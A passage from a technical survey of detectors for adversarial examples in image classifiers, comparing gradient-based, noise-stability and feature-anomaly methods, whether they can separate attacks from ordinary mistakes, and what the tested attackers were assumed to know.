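GraN's average AUROC in those tests was 0.941, compared with 0.897 for LID and 0.938 for the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far a picture's internal values are from those typical of the nearest class. The averages cover four attacks, three datasets and two networks. GraN and the Mahalanobis detector are too close to choose between on accuracy, but GraN is a good choice where memory is scarce. Lust and Condurache acknowledge that it still needs examples of misclassified pictures for training, and they leave generalisation to unknown kinds of error for future work.

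These attacks targeted only the classifier. GraN's blur is fixed, so an informed attacker could apply it during the attack and look for an image that the network confidently misclassifies both before and after blurring.

### A threshold on the input gradient

A detector can also take the gradient with respect to the picture instead of the weights. *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) tested a simple version that flags a picture if this gradient is too large.

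They first used the size of the gradient to predict which natural pictures are easy to attack. If $\ell(x)$ is the loss and an attack moves the picture a short distance $\epsilon$ in the steepest direction, the new loss is approximately

$$\ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|$$

If the network starts to make mistakes once the loss reaches $\ell_0$, the attack has to move the picture by about $(\ell_0 - \ell(x))/\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|$. For example, if the loss has to rise by 2, a gradient norm of 4 gives an estimated distance of 0.5, while a norm of 20 gives 0.1. Pictures with large gradients are therefore easier to attack. Finlay and colleagues also expected that attacks that follow the gradient would move pictures into regions where the gradient is large, so they tried using the size of the gradient to detect attacks.

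A detector can't compute the loss against the true label, so it computes the gradient of the network's output for each class and takes the largest $L_2$ norm as its score. Finlay and colleagues aimed for a false positive rate of 5% on CIFAR-10, which gave a threshold of 2.45. They tested the detector against PGD, C&W and the boundary attack, which uses only the network's final decisions, not its gradients. They also designed a version of C&W that tries to evade the detector by adding a penalty on the size of the gradient.

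| Pictures | Flagged | Median $L_2$ change |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 6% | none |
| PGD | 96% | 0.31 |
| Boundary attack | 100% | 0.36 |
| C&W | 100% | 0.34 |
| Evasive C&W | 22% | 0.81 |

The boundary attack's result suggests that attacks can produce large gradients without following the gradient. The ordinary attacks all stopped changing a picture once the network misclassified it, so the altered pictures were probably near a decision boundary, where a network's output changes quickly. The test included no attack that continued far past the boundary, where the gradient should become small again. With two classes, the slope of a softmax probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of the difference between the logits. That factor is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

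The evasive attack got past the detector 78% of the time, but its median $L_2$ change was 0.81, compared with 0.34 for ordinary C&W. Spread evenly, a change of 0.81 would shift each of the 3,072 colour values by less than 4/255. It is hard to say how much protection the larger change provides, because researchers disagree about what is visible. Finlay and colleagues describe an $L_2$ change of 0.1 as just visible, whereas Carlini and Wagner describe changes averaging 1.1 on the same dataset as imperceptible.

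The 22% may also overstate how well the detector resists an informed attacker. The attack penalised the gradient of the loss, but the detector measures the gradients of the network's outputs. An attack that penalised the detector's own score might have evaded it more often. The test also probably used a network trained to have small gradients, which make it harder to attack. Training such networks was Finlay and colleagues' main aim, and their undefended CIFAR-10 network had a median attack distance of 0.09, well below the 0.31 for PGD in the detection test. The detector might work less well on an ordinary network.

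The word "gradient" has another meaning in image processing, which can cause confusion when comparing detectors. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes a detector that computes 51 features of a picture, including gradient and edge features, and gives them to a simple classifier. These gradients describe how the picture changes from place to place and don't involve the protected network, so the link between gradient size and confidence doesn't apply to them.

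### Attacks that make the gradient smaller

BIM-B provides the missing test of confident errors because it continues well past the first mistake. In *Gradient Similarity*, Dhaliwal and Shintre measured the $L_2$ norm of the gradient with respect to the weights, without GraN's smoothing, for each attacked input and its original. They used MNIST, two classes from CIFAR-10 (which they call CIFAR2), and DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that a network classifies as harmless or malicious. The table shows how often the attacked version had the larger norm.

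| Dataset | DeepFool | C&W | JSMA | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 98% | 64% |
| CIFAR2 | 100% | 88% | 99% | 21% | 93% | 2% |
| DREBIN | not tested | not tested | 40% | 10% | 44% | 50% |

Dhaliwal and Shintre describe BIM-B as the only exception to the rule that attacks raise the gradient norm. That roughly fits the MNIST results, but FGSM also lowered the norm for most CIFAR2 pictures, and no attack raised it for more than half of the DREBIN apps.

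They explain the BIM-B result by distance from the boundary. Near a boundary, a small change to the weights can change the loss a lot, so the gradient is large. BIM-B pushes the picture into a region where such a change affects the loss much less. This agrees with the last-layer formula, where the norm approaches zero as the network becomes certain. FGSM may have had the same effect on CIFAR2, because it took one large step and changed the pictures more than BIM-B did (an average $L_2$ change of 5.43 against 4.42).

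A one-sided threshold on the norm therefore can't catch both kinds of error. On CIFAR2, flagging large norms would miss most BIM-B pictures, while flagging small ones would miss most DeepFool pictures. An informed attacker could also stop between these extremes, where the norm is typical of natural pictures.

### Using the gradient's direction as well

Dhaliwal and Shintre's main detector also uses the direction of the gradient. It uses cosine similarity to compare the gradient for the incoming picture with the gradients for a set of training pictures. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If two gradients point the same way, the same small change to the weights would reduce the loss on both pictures.

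The idea comes from influence functions, which estimate how the loss on one picture would change if a training picture were given more or less weight. An exact calculation needs the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. Dhaliwal and Shintre left this matrix out. On 1,000 MNIST training pictures, they found that including it changed the length of the gradients by an almost constant factor of about 100 and hardly changed their direction.

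The gradient of a natural picture usually closely matched that of at least one training picture in direction. For BIM-B pictures, the best match was worse than the original's in 93% of cases on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR2. The direction could therefore reveal some confident errors that the norm did not. A logistic regression on the similarities reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 against every unaware attack on all three datasets. When Dhaliwal and Shintre left one attack out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy on MNIST was at least 96.7% for five of the six attacks, but only 78.1% for BIM-B.

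They then tested a fully informed attacker against a simpler detector with one threshold for the norm and another for the best similarity. The attack searched for a misclassified picture whose gradient was small and pointed in the same direction as the gradient of a chosen training picture. On MNIST, the detector's AUROC was still between 0.87 and 0.96. On CIFAR2, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.59, close to random guessing.

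The attacks on CIFAR2 did need large changes, with average $L_2$ distances between 4.47 and 5.61. A budget of 8/255 allows at most about 1.74, so the results don't show whether the detector would also fail at that budget. Dhaliwal and Shintre can't fully explain the difference between the datasets. They suggest that they compared each CIFAR2 picture with too few training pictures, and that colour photographs are much more varied than digits. They take the MNIST result as evidence that a detector can resist informed attackers, but the CIFAR2 result supports Carlini and Wagner's advice not to judge a detector on MNIST alone.

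### How the direction changes under noise

*Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2020) combines gradient directions with randomised inference. Its detector makes only one copy of the input picture with random noise added, then searches a reference collection for the most similar natural picture with the same predicted class. It takes one small FGSM step from each of the three pictures and records how the step changes the values in a late layer of the network.

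The detector compares the directions of these changes between each pair of pictures, which gives three similarity scores. It repeats this with steps based on each of the four most likely classes. A random forest (a combination of many decision trees) then uses the scores to classify the picture as natural or attacked. Wu and colleagues found that noise hardly changed these directions for natural pictures but changed them considerably for attacked ones. The directions for attacked pictures also differed from those for natural pictures in the wrongly assigned class.

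The detector's AUROC averaged 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet, across five attacks and two networks for each dataset. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on FGSM, it usually did almost as well on other attacks. Its lowest score was 0.837, against C&W on one of the ImageNet networks, compared with 0.910 when the training data included C&W.

They also tried a fully informed attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with changes of up to a tenth of the brightness range. They tested two step sizes and compared their detector with a simpler test that measures how far one draw of noise changes the network's output.

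| Detector | AUROC | Attacks that fooled the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple noise test | 0.530 and 0.531 | 79.4% and 78.0% |
| Directions for one class | 0.533 and 0.608 | 74.9% and 70.9% |
| Directions for four classes | 0.641 and 0.625 | 53.5% and 60.3% |

Using four classes made it harder to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, but the detector still did only somewhat better than chance. The attack was probably weaker than it could have been, because it followed the design of Yu and colleagues' informed attack, which Tramèr and colleagues later replaced with a much stronger one.

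Gradient directions can also help researchers study how an attack and a detector interact, even if the detector doesn't use them. Yun and colleagues compared gradient directions for their 2025 detector, which looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers and combines two scores. On 1,000 successful PGD pictures from CIFAR-10, they compared the input gradient for causing a misclassification with the input gradient for lowering one of the scores. The two gradients largely opposed each other, with a median cosine similarity of −0.762, and they conflicted to some degree for 99.8% of the pictures. On natural pictures, the median was −0.031. The detector's other score showed no such conflict on the PGD pictures, with a median of 0.088.

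The first result means that a small step that lowers that score usually weakens the misclassification. The result covers only pictures close to those PGD has already produced. An attacker who searches differently might still find a misclassified picture with a low score, as Tramèr and colleagues did when they broke Yu and colleagues' detector.

### Labels that mark every class as correct

GraN's gradient shrinks for confident errors because the loss treats the predicted class as the correct label. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) instead use a "confounding label", which is a label the network never saw in training. Theirs marks every class as correct at once. They argue that this gradient measures how much the network would have to change to represent the picture properly, and that an unusual picture needs a larger change.

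The loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With $N$ classes and a label of 1 for all of them, it reduces to

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln \hat{y}_i$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the probability of class $i$. Suppose a network is certain that a picture shows a frog. Its answer for frog matches the label, but its answers for the other classes contribute a large loss, so the gradient doesn't vanish. This removes the main reason that GraN's unsmoothed gradient would fail on a confident error.

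The detector runs the picture through the network once, computes the squared $L_2$ norm of the gradient for each set of weights, and passes the norms to a small neural network, which Lee and colleagues trained on natural and attacked pictures. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, they found that attacked pictures had larger gradients overall, although the difference was clearer in some layers than in others. The detector's AUROC ranged from 0.896 to 0.985 across six attacks and two classifiers. The table compares four of the attacks on one classifier.

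| Attack | Confounding labels | Mahalanobis | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.935 | 1.000 | 0.901 |
| BIM | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| C&W | 0.971 | 0.928 | 0.765 |
| PGD | 0.958 | 0.760 | 0.675 |

The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 1.000 against BIM but only 0.760 against PGD. These attacks are nearly the same, so the gap may come partly from the settings of the attacks or the detector. Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector over the range that its designers had used. They note that it did worst on attacks missing from the original tests, and suggest that those attacks might need settings outside that range. Their own detector gave more consistent results without such tuning, which is a practical advantage, but the comparison doesn't show that gradients contain more information about attacks. The tests also don't show how easily an informed attacker could control the norms,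 because the attacks were designed to fool only the classifier.

### Why GradNorm treats a small gradient as suspicious

*On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced GradNorm, which uses a similar loss but flags small gradients instead of large ones. GradNorm is meant to detect unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, data, such as a picture of a house number given to a network trained on animals and vehicles. Such data need not come from an attacker, and it may not belong to any class the network knows.

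GradNorm measures how far the network's probabilities are from a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the loss, at its standard setting, as the average of $-\ln p_i$ over the classes. This has the same form as Lee and colleagues' loss, except that GradNorm uses softmax probabilities, which must add up to 1. The score is the norm of the gradient with respect to the weights of the whole network or of only some layers. GradNorm needs no training on unusual inputs.

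The last layer again shows how the score behaves. With $C$ classes, the gradient for the logit of class $i$ is $p_i - 1/C$. If only the predicted class has a probability above $1/C$, the $L_1$ norm for the last layer is

$$2\left(p - \frac{1}{C}\right)\|h\|_1$$

GraN's norm contains $1 - p$, so it falls as confidence rises, whereas GradNorm's norm rises. The table shows both norms for ten classes, using the same picture and assuming that the nine classes not predicted share the remaining probability equally.

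| Probability of the predicted class | GraN's last-layer norm | GradNorm's last-layer norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | $0.02\,\|h\|_1$ | $1.78\,\|h\|_1$ |
| 0.30 | $1.40\,\|h\|_1$ | $0.40\,\|h\|_1$ |
| 0.10 | $1.80\,\|h\|_1$ | $0$ |

The two norms in each row add up to $1.80\,\|h\|_1$, so for features of a given size, one rises by exactly as much as the other falls. A network is often less confident about unfamiliar pictures, which makes GraN's norm larger and GradNorm's smaller. Both detectors therefore treat low confidence as suspicious, although GraN flags large gradients and GradNorm flags small ones.

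*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024) describes a similar contrast. Its method estimates a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabelled data from the gradients of ordinary cross-entropy, using labels that the method generates. These gradients are expected to be larger when the new data differ from the training data. The paper calls the reason for GradNorm's smaller gradients on unfamiliar data "still unclear". The last-layer formula explains how low confidence produces a small norm, but not why a network should have low confidence or small features on unfamiliar data. Sometimes it has neither, as with Smith and Gal's "holes", where a network was confident about meaningless shapes.

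The formula also suggests that GradNorm would detect confident attacks poorly. If PGD raises the probability of a wrong class from 0.90 to 0.9999, GradNorm's last-layer norm rises from $1.60\,\|h\|_1$ to about $1.80\,\|h\|_1$, assuming the features stay the same size. The attacked picture would then score as more familiar than many natural ones.

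## Can these detectors tell an attack from an ordinary mistake?

A large gradient or an unstable answer suggests that the network may be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the cause is an attacker, a noisy camera or an image that is hard to classify. Papers on detection often merge three tasks, each of which labels the four kinds of input differently.

| Kind of input | Correct against wrong | Natural against altered | Attack against ordinary mistake |
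|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified natural input | Correct | Natural | Not included |
| Ordinary mistake | Wrong | Natural | Mistake |
| Successful attack | Wrong | Altered | Attack |
| Failed attack | Correct | Altered | Not included |

A detector could flag every wrong answer and no correct ones, and its alarms would still not distinguish attacks from ordinary mistakes.

Attacks and ordinary mistakes call for different responses. After an ordinary mistake, the system only needs to abstain, for example by passing the picture to a person or waiting for the next camera frame. During an attack, the next frame may be altered too, and the operator may want to block the sender and re-examine earlier pictures from the same source. An operator who confuses the two may block an innocent user or let an attacker keep trying.

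Some researchers doubt that attacks differ fundamentally from ordinary mistakes. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, find it unclear how errors caused by small malicious changes pose a different kind of security problem from other errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial inputs and errors on randomly corrupted pictures are two forms of the same phenomenon. If they are right, a score that measures weaknesses in the network should rise for both. This is fine for a car that only has to detect when its classifier is unreliable, but it is a problem for an operator deciding whether to block someone.

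### What GraN's tests measure

Lust and Condurache trained GraN to separate correct classifications from wrong ones. Two of their tests involved no attacker. In one, the detector had to separate the network's ordinary mistakes from an equal number of correctly classified pictures. In the other, they added enough Gaussian noise to correctly classified pictures that the network got half of them wrong, and the detector had to separate that half from the rest. The table gives the AUROC for GraN and for LID, the nearest-neighbour detector.

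| Dataset | Detector | Ordinary mistakes | Noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GraN | 0.933 | 0.940 |
| MNIST | LID | 0.974 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | GraN | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 0.873 | 0.817 |
| SVHN | GraN | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| SVHN | LID | 0.835 | 0.808 |

Whether GraN finds an attack more easily than an ordinary mistake depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC is 0.999 against C&W but 0.847 against BIM-A, which is lower than its score for ordinary mistakes.

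The noise test also better isolates GraN's ability to predict errors, because all its pictures are noisy and a detector can't identify the misclassified ones from signs of noise alone. In the attack tests, every misclassified picture is altered and every correctly classified one is untouched, so a detector can score well by picking up signs of alteration. This may account for part of the gap between 0.892 and 0.999. Including the discarded failed attacks among the correctly classified pictures would have helped to check this.

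In their later tests on larger networks, Lust and Condurache used three kinds of sensor noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in poor light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. They again adjusted the noise until the network misclassified half the pictures. They also tested unfamiliar pictures from other datasets. The table compares the average AUROCs with those for attacks.

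| Test | GraN | Mahalanobis | Third detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 0.941 | 0.938 | 0.897 (LID) |
| Unfamiliar data | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.924 (ODIN) |
| Ordinary mistakes, with and without noise | 0.892 | 0.734 | 0.761 (blur and confidence) |

ODIN detects unfamiliar data and takes a small gradient step on the picture before classifying it. The "blur and confidence" detector uses GraN's blur but measures only the change in the predicted class's probability. GraN outperforms it, which suggests that the gradients help detection.

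The Mahalanobis detector did nearly as well as GraN on attacks and unfamiliar data but much worse on ordinary mistakes. Lust and Condurache suggest that the noisy pictures lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers, where the network's internal values are still near those for correctly classified pictures. The Mahalanobis detector measures distance from those values, whereas GraN measures how strongly the network's output conflicts with its prediction.

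This suggests a way to separate the two kinds of error. If GraN flags a picture but the Mahalanobis detector doesn't, an ordinary mistake is more likely. If both flag it, an attack is more likely, although it could also be an unaltered picture of something unfamiliar. Lust and Condurache didn't test this combination, and they trained each detector separately for each test, so a Mahalanobis detector trained on attacks might respond to ordinary mistakes differently from one trained on those mistakes.

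### Why two high scores don't separate the errors

Suppose a detector gives four correctly classified pictures scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20. Four ordinary mistakes score 0.60, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.95, and four attacks score 0.65, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. The detector separates both attacks and mistakes from correct answers with an AUROC of 1. But an attack scores higher than a mistake in only 8 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC for attacks against mistakes is 0.5, the same as guessing.

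A gap between the two AUROCs doesn't show whether a detector can tell attacks from ordinary mistakes either. Suppose every attack scores higher than every correctly classified picture, and the AUROC for ordinary mistakes against correctly classified pictures is 0.89, roughly as in GraN's CIFAR-10 results. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Where the ordinary mistakes score | Mistakes against correct answers | Attacks against mistakes |
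|---|---|---|
| 78% mixed in with the attacks, 22% mixed in with the correct answers | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 78% above every attack, 22% mixed in with the correct answers | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| All above 89% of the correct answers and below every attack | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The published figures are consistent with anything from excellent separation of attacks from ordinary mistakes to scores that tend to rank mistakes above attacks. Finding out which is true requires comparing the two kinds of error directly.

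### A score that rises more for attacks

One paper comes close to making that comparison. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, run the classifier on a picture $x$ and on a changed copy $t(x)$, usually its mirror image. Their score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two lists of class probabilities:

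$$D = \sum_c F_c(x)\ln\frac{F_c(x)}{F_c(t(x))}$$

If mirroring the picture changes the probabilities for two classes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15), the score is 0.01. If it changes them to (0.2, 0.8), the score is 1.15.

Bahat and colleagues plotted this score for 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with separate histograms for correct answers, ordinary mistakes and C&W attacks. They describe the separation between attacks and mistakes as "fairly good", and the separation between attacks and correct answers as even better. The score was less useful for separating mistakes from correct answers. The AUROC was 0.966 for attacks but 0.823 for ordinary mistakes, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the network's five most likely.

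This is the best evidence here that one score can help to separate the two kinds of error, but Bahat and colleagues don't give an AUROC for telling attacks from mistakes. The attacks in the histogram were also targeted. A targeted attack might make a network label a truck as a frog, whereas without an attack the network is more likely to confuse a truck with an automobile. Untargeted attacks also often lead to a similar class, so they might look more like ordinary mistakes.

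An informed attacker can also lower the score. At the detector's default setting, between 93% and 100% of informed attacks scored below a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of pictures. A setting that made the score depend more on the few most likely classes reduced this to between 53% and 84%, and the attacks then needed much larger changes. An attacker who only wanted to pass for an ordinary mistake would not need to lower the score as far, because many mistakes score above that threshold.

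Bahat and colleagues suggest using two detectors in turn. The simple score would first reject attacks, and a small neural network would then look for ordinary mistakes among the remaining pictures. The operator would learn the likely cause of a rejection from which detector made it. On ImageNet, the network had an AUROC of 0.884 for ordinary mistakes, compared with 0.823 for the simple score. Bahat and colleagues warn that an attacker might make the second detector reject pictures that the classifier gets right.

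### Confidence and stability together

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, also found that stability is more useful for detecting attacks than for finding ordinary mistakes. They apply six mild changes to each picture: rotation, brightness, contrast, noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is $0.5S + 0.5(1-D)$, where $S$ is the share of changes that leave the label the same and $D$ is the average change in confidence. A picture that keeps its label under five of the six changes, with an average change in confidence of 0.10, scores 0.87.

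On unaltered pictures, this score found mistakes less well than the network's confidence did, in every family of models they tried. They explain this with an inequality. A change to the picture can change the label only if

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

where $\gamma$ is the predicted class's lead over its nearest rival, measured in logits, and $\Delta$ is the list of changes to all the logits. If $\Delta$ has a length of 3, the label can't change when the lead is above about 4.2. Stability therefore depends on the lead, which the network's output already gives, and on how far the logits move. Among unaltered pictures with similar leads, the size of that movement predicted mistakes with an AUROC of only 0.515.

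Stability can help identify an attack when the attack has inflated the model's confidence. Against PGD with a budget of 2/255, the consistency score detected attacked pictures with an AUROC of 0.83. Using low confidence as the sign of an attack gave an AUROC of only 0.37, because attacked pictures usually had higher confidence than clean ones. A system might therefore treat an unconfident answer as an ordinary mistake and a confident but unstable one as an attack.

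Accidental noise would undermine this rule. On CIFAR-10 pictures corrupted by noise, the consistency score again detected mistakes better than the logit lead, and its advantage was larger when the network was more overconfident. A picture from a faulty camera could therefore be mistaken for an attack. Kalita and Singh also report that an attacker who penalises instability can evade the detector, although such attacks succeed much less often.

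### Ambiguous pictures and unfamiliar ones

Smith and Gal's distinction between ambiguous data and lack of knowledge suggests another way to find the cause. If ordinary mistakes came only from ambiguous pictures, and attacks always made the random versions of a network disagree, high mutual information would point to an attack.

Neither condition holds in general. A clear picture of an unusual truck may be unlike anything in the training data, so the versions may disagree about it as they might about an attack. An attack that pushes a picture well past the boundary can make all the versions give the same wrong answer. An informed attacker could also look for a picture for which every version rates two classes as equally plausible, as happens with an ambiguous digit.

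With dropout, a confident attack can evidently look less uncertain than many ordinary mistakes, although the evidence comes from two different datasets. In Bahat and colleagues' tests, dropout had an AUROC of 0.834 for detecting ordinary mistakes on CIFAR-100, the same as plain confidence. When they made C&W attacks on CIFAR-10 more confident, dropout's AUROC for detecting the attacks fell to about 0.5 or below.

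Ordinary mistakes can be stable as well. Kalita and Singh found that models trained on OCTMNIST, a set of retinal scans, gave many wrong answers that stayed the same under the mild changes. This was partly because the classes appeared in different proportions in the training and test data. Correcting for the difference closed about 40% of the gap between the models' accuracy and their average consistency. A low uncertainty score therefore can't distinguish a confidently misclassified attack from this kind of mistake.

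### AdvCheck combines both kinds of error

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2023) designed the detector in *AdvCheck* to flag both attacks and ordinary mistakes. It computes a "local gradient", which measures how the predicted class's score changes with each value in one hidden layer. A small neural network then labels the picture "benign" or "misclassified".

Chen and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 detector without any attacks, using 10 correctly classified pictures and 200 that the classifier got wrong after they added random noise. The detector caught at least 98% of the adversarial pictures from each of eight attacks on one CIFAR-10 network, and flagged none of the benign pictures. However, the PGD and BIM attacks were very large, with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, more than nine times the usual 8/255.

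The test of ordinary mistakes used 500 training pictures that the network misclassified and 500 pictures altered to imitate weather. AdvCheck caught up to 97%, while the other detectors averaged about 70%. A network's mistakes on its own training data may not be typical of its mistakes on new pictures, so the test needs repeating on a separate test set.

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to ordinary mistakes having local gradients similar to those of attacks, which would also make the two hard to tell apart. Suppose AdvCheck protects a network that is 91% accurate, and 100 of 100,000 pictures are attacks. The network misclassifies about 8,990 of the other 99,900. If the detector catches 97% of these mistakes and 99% of the attacks, and never flags a correct answer, it raises about 8,820 alarms, of which only 99 are attacks. The detector separates correct answers from wrong ones very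 well, but an operator who treated each alarm as an attack would be wrong about 99% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to imitate the local gradients of benign pictures. The detector caught between 81.6% and 96.4% of these attacks. On both networks, the detection rate was lowest when the attack put the most weight on evasion. Chen and colleagues tried no stronger weighting and ran the attack for only ten rounds, so a better attack might well evade the detector more often.

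### Naming the type of attack

A system that could recognise particular attacks might be better able to rule out ordinary mistakes. Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues built one called DeClaW in *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors*. It takes the 40,960 values that a CIFAR-10 network computes in one hidden layer and compares them with their usual averages and spreads. It then summarises the values in an anomaly feature vector of 176 numbers, such as how many values are unusually high or low and how their histogram differs from that of natural pictures. A second neural network uses this vector to label the picture as clean or as the product of one of eleven attacks.

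DeClaW detected attacks with 96% accuracy on attacked pictures and 93% on clean ones. It was less accurate at identifying which attack was used. Manohar-Alers and colleagues merged attacks that the system often confused, leaving six groups, and accuracy rose to about 93%. One group contains six of the eleven attacks, including C&W, DeepFool and a version of PGD with a different loss.

BIM and ordinary PGD kept separate labels, although they differ mainly in PGD's random start. The labels may therefore partly reflect each attack's settings, such as its budget or number of steps, which an attacker can easily change. Manohar-Alers and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the system against an attacker who knows about it.

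DeClaW has no label for ordinary mistakes. Its clean class contains all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, including any that the classifier gets wrong, so it learns to separate natural pictures from altered ones. That is a better starting point for identifying attacks than training on errors alone. But DeClaW flagged about 7% of clean pictures as attacks, and the results don't show how many of those the classifier had misclassified. If most were misclassified, DeClaW would be much worse at separating attacks from ordinary mistakes than its overall accuracy suggests.

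### What a direct test would need

Lust and Condurache, Bahat and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all scored both kinds of error, but none reports an AUROC for separating attacks from ordinary mistakes. Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Untrustworthy Predictions in Neural Networks by Geometric Gradient Analysis*, also plotted the two side by side. They compute an input gradient for every possible class and measure how closely the gradients' directions agree. For correctly classified pictures, the gradients for the classes the network did not predict tend to point the same way. On MNIST, the average agreement helped distinguish several kinds of picture that confidence alone did not. But their final detector learns only from correctly classified pictures, so it can flag a picture as unusual but cannot identify the cause.

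Newer work makes similar comparisons. Kalita and Singh report an AUROC of 0.83 for separating attacked pictures from clean ones. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a detector for models similar to CLIP and also reports AUROCs for this comparison.

Researchers could use data they already have to test directly whether a detector can tell attacks from ordinary mistakes. They would compare successful attacks with ordinary mistakes in which the network was equally confident and confused similar classes, so that the detector couldn't rely on differences in confidence or class. The ordinary mistakes should include some made on noisy and unfamiliar pictures. The most useful result would be the share of attacks the detector identifies when it wrongly labels only 1% of ordinary mistakes as attacks. Researchers would then need to repeat the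 test with an attacker who tries to imitate an ordinary mistake.

Even a good result would leave one case unsolved, in which the attacker uses an unaltered picture that the classifier gets wrong. *MagNet* (2017) notes that an attacker could search for such natural pictures, but it counts them as test errors rather than adversarial examples. It considers the search inefficient because people would have to collect and label the pictures. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a definition based on intent, under which an adversarial example doesn't have to be a slightly changed clean picture and doesn't have to fool the classifier.

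An attacker might submit a natural picture because the network misclassifies it, but an innocent user could submit the same picture. A detector that uses only the picture and the network can't distinguish the two submissions, and any difference between their scores comes from the detector's own randomness. To tell them apart, the operator would need other evidence, such as what else the sender has submitted.

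## What do these detectors assume the attacker knows?

A record of what someone has submitted also suggests what they could have learned, because every reply reveals something about the system. Researchers who test detectors rarely consider what an attacker could learn this way. They usually describe the attacker as unaware, partly informed or fully informed, but each label combines several kinds of knowledge that a real attacker might have separately.

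### The parts of an attacker's knowledge

| What the attacker knows | How it helps |
|---|---|
| That a detector exists | The attacker can try to evade it as well as fool the classifier |
| The type of detector | They can choose a suitable goal, such as keeping the gradient small |
| The classifier's weights | They can compute gradients exactly instead of estimating them |
| The detector's parameters and threshold | They can check in advance whether a picture will pass |
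| The training data | They can train a similar classifier and detector to practise on |
| The distribution of the random noise | They can look for a picture that passes under most draws |
| The actual random draws | They can tailor a picture to the exact test it will face |

An attacker can have almost any combination of these. Carlini and Wagner's unaware attacker has the classifier's weights but doesn't know that a detector exists, which could happen if a company added a secret detector to a classifier that anyone can download. People who attack an online service often don't have the weights, because the company keeps them on its own computers, but they learn from the first refusal that there is some kind of filter.

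Knowing the type of detector can be almost as useful as knowing its parameters, because some detectors have very few. GraN adds 35 parameters to its CIFAR-10 classifier. An attacker who has the classifier's weights and has read the paper could estimate those parameters by fitting the same regression to their own images. The log-odds test stores a mean, a standard deviation and a threshold for each ordered pair of classes, or 270 numbers for ten classes. The dropout score reuses the classifier's weights and adds little more than a threshold.

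An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge, and includes how many pictures they can submit and what the system returns for each one. *Beware the Black-Box* distinguishes systems that return only a label from those that return the probability of every class, since the probabilities give the attacker much more information. If the system has a detector, the attacker also learns more when it returns an error message for a detected picture than when it flags the picture silently.

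The perturbation budget is a separate limit on how much the attacker can change the image, whatever they know. An attacker who knows everything but can barely change the image may do worse than one who knows little but has a large budget.

### What the original tests covered

The table compares six detectors. It describes Carlini and Wagner's tests of the dropout score and the designers' own main tests of the other five.

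| Detector | Attacker described | What the attacks could use | Missing from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout score | Unaware, partly informed and fully informed | The classifier's weights or a substitute's, and the dropout distribution | Attackers who see only labels; repeated submissions |
| Log-odds test | Unaware and fully informed | The weights and the noise distribution | Attackers without the weights; imitation of natural confidence |
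| Noise and gradient steps combined | Unaware and fully informed | The weights and every criterion | An attack with enough weight on evasion |
| Threshold on the input gradient | One who tries to evade the detector | The weights and the type of detector | An attack on the detector's exact score |
| Gradient similarity | Unaware and fully informed | The weights and the gradients of training pictures | An informed attack on the main detector, not a simpler version |
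| GraN | None | The classifier's weights only | Any attack aimed at the detector; attackers without the weights |

Lust and Condurache never say what GraN's attacker knows, so readers have to infer it from the experiments. All five attacks use the classifier's gradients and ignore the detector, which corresponds to an attacker who has full access to the classifier but is unaware of the detector. The defender knew in advance which attack to expect.

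This omission is more serious because of why they built a detector. They write that a new attack can usually be found for each technique that makes a network robust, and they present detection as a way to avoid this problem. But Carlini and Wagner had shown three years earlier that attackers can find new attacks against detectors too. The omission matters less for GraN's other purpose, catching ordinary mistakes, which involve no attacker.

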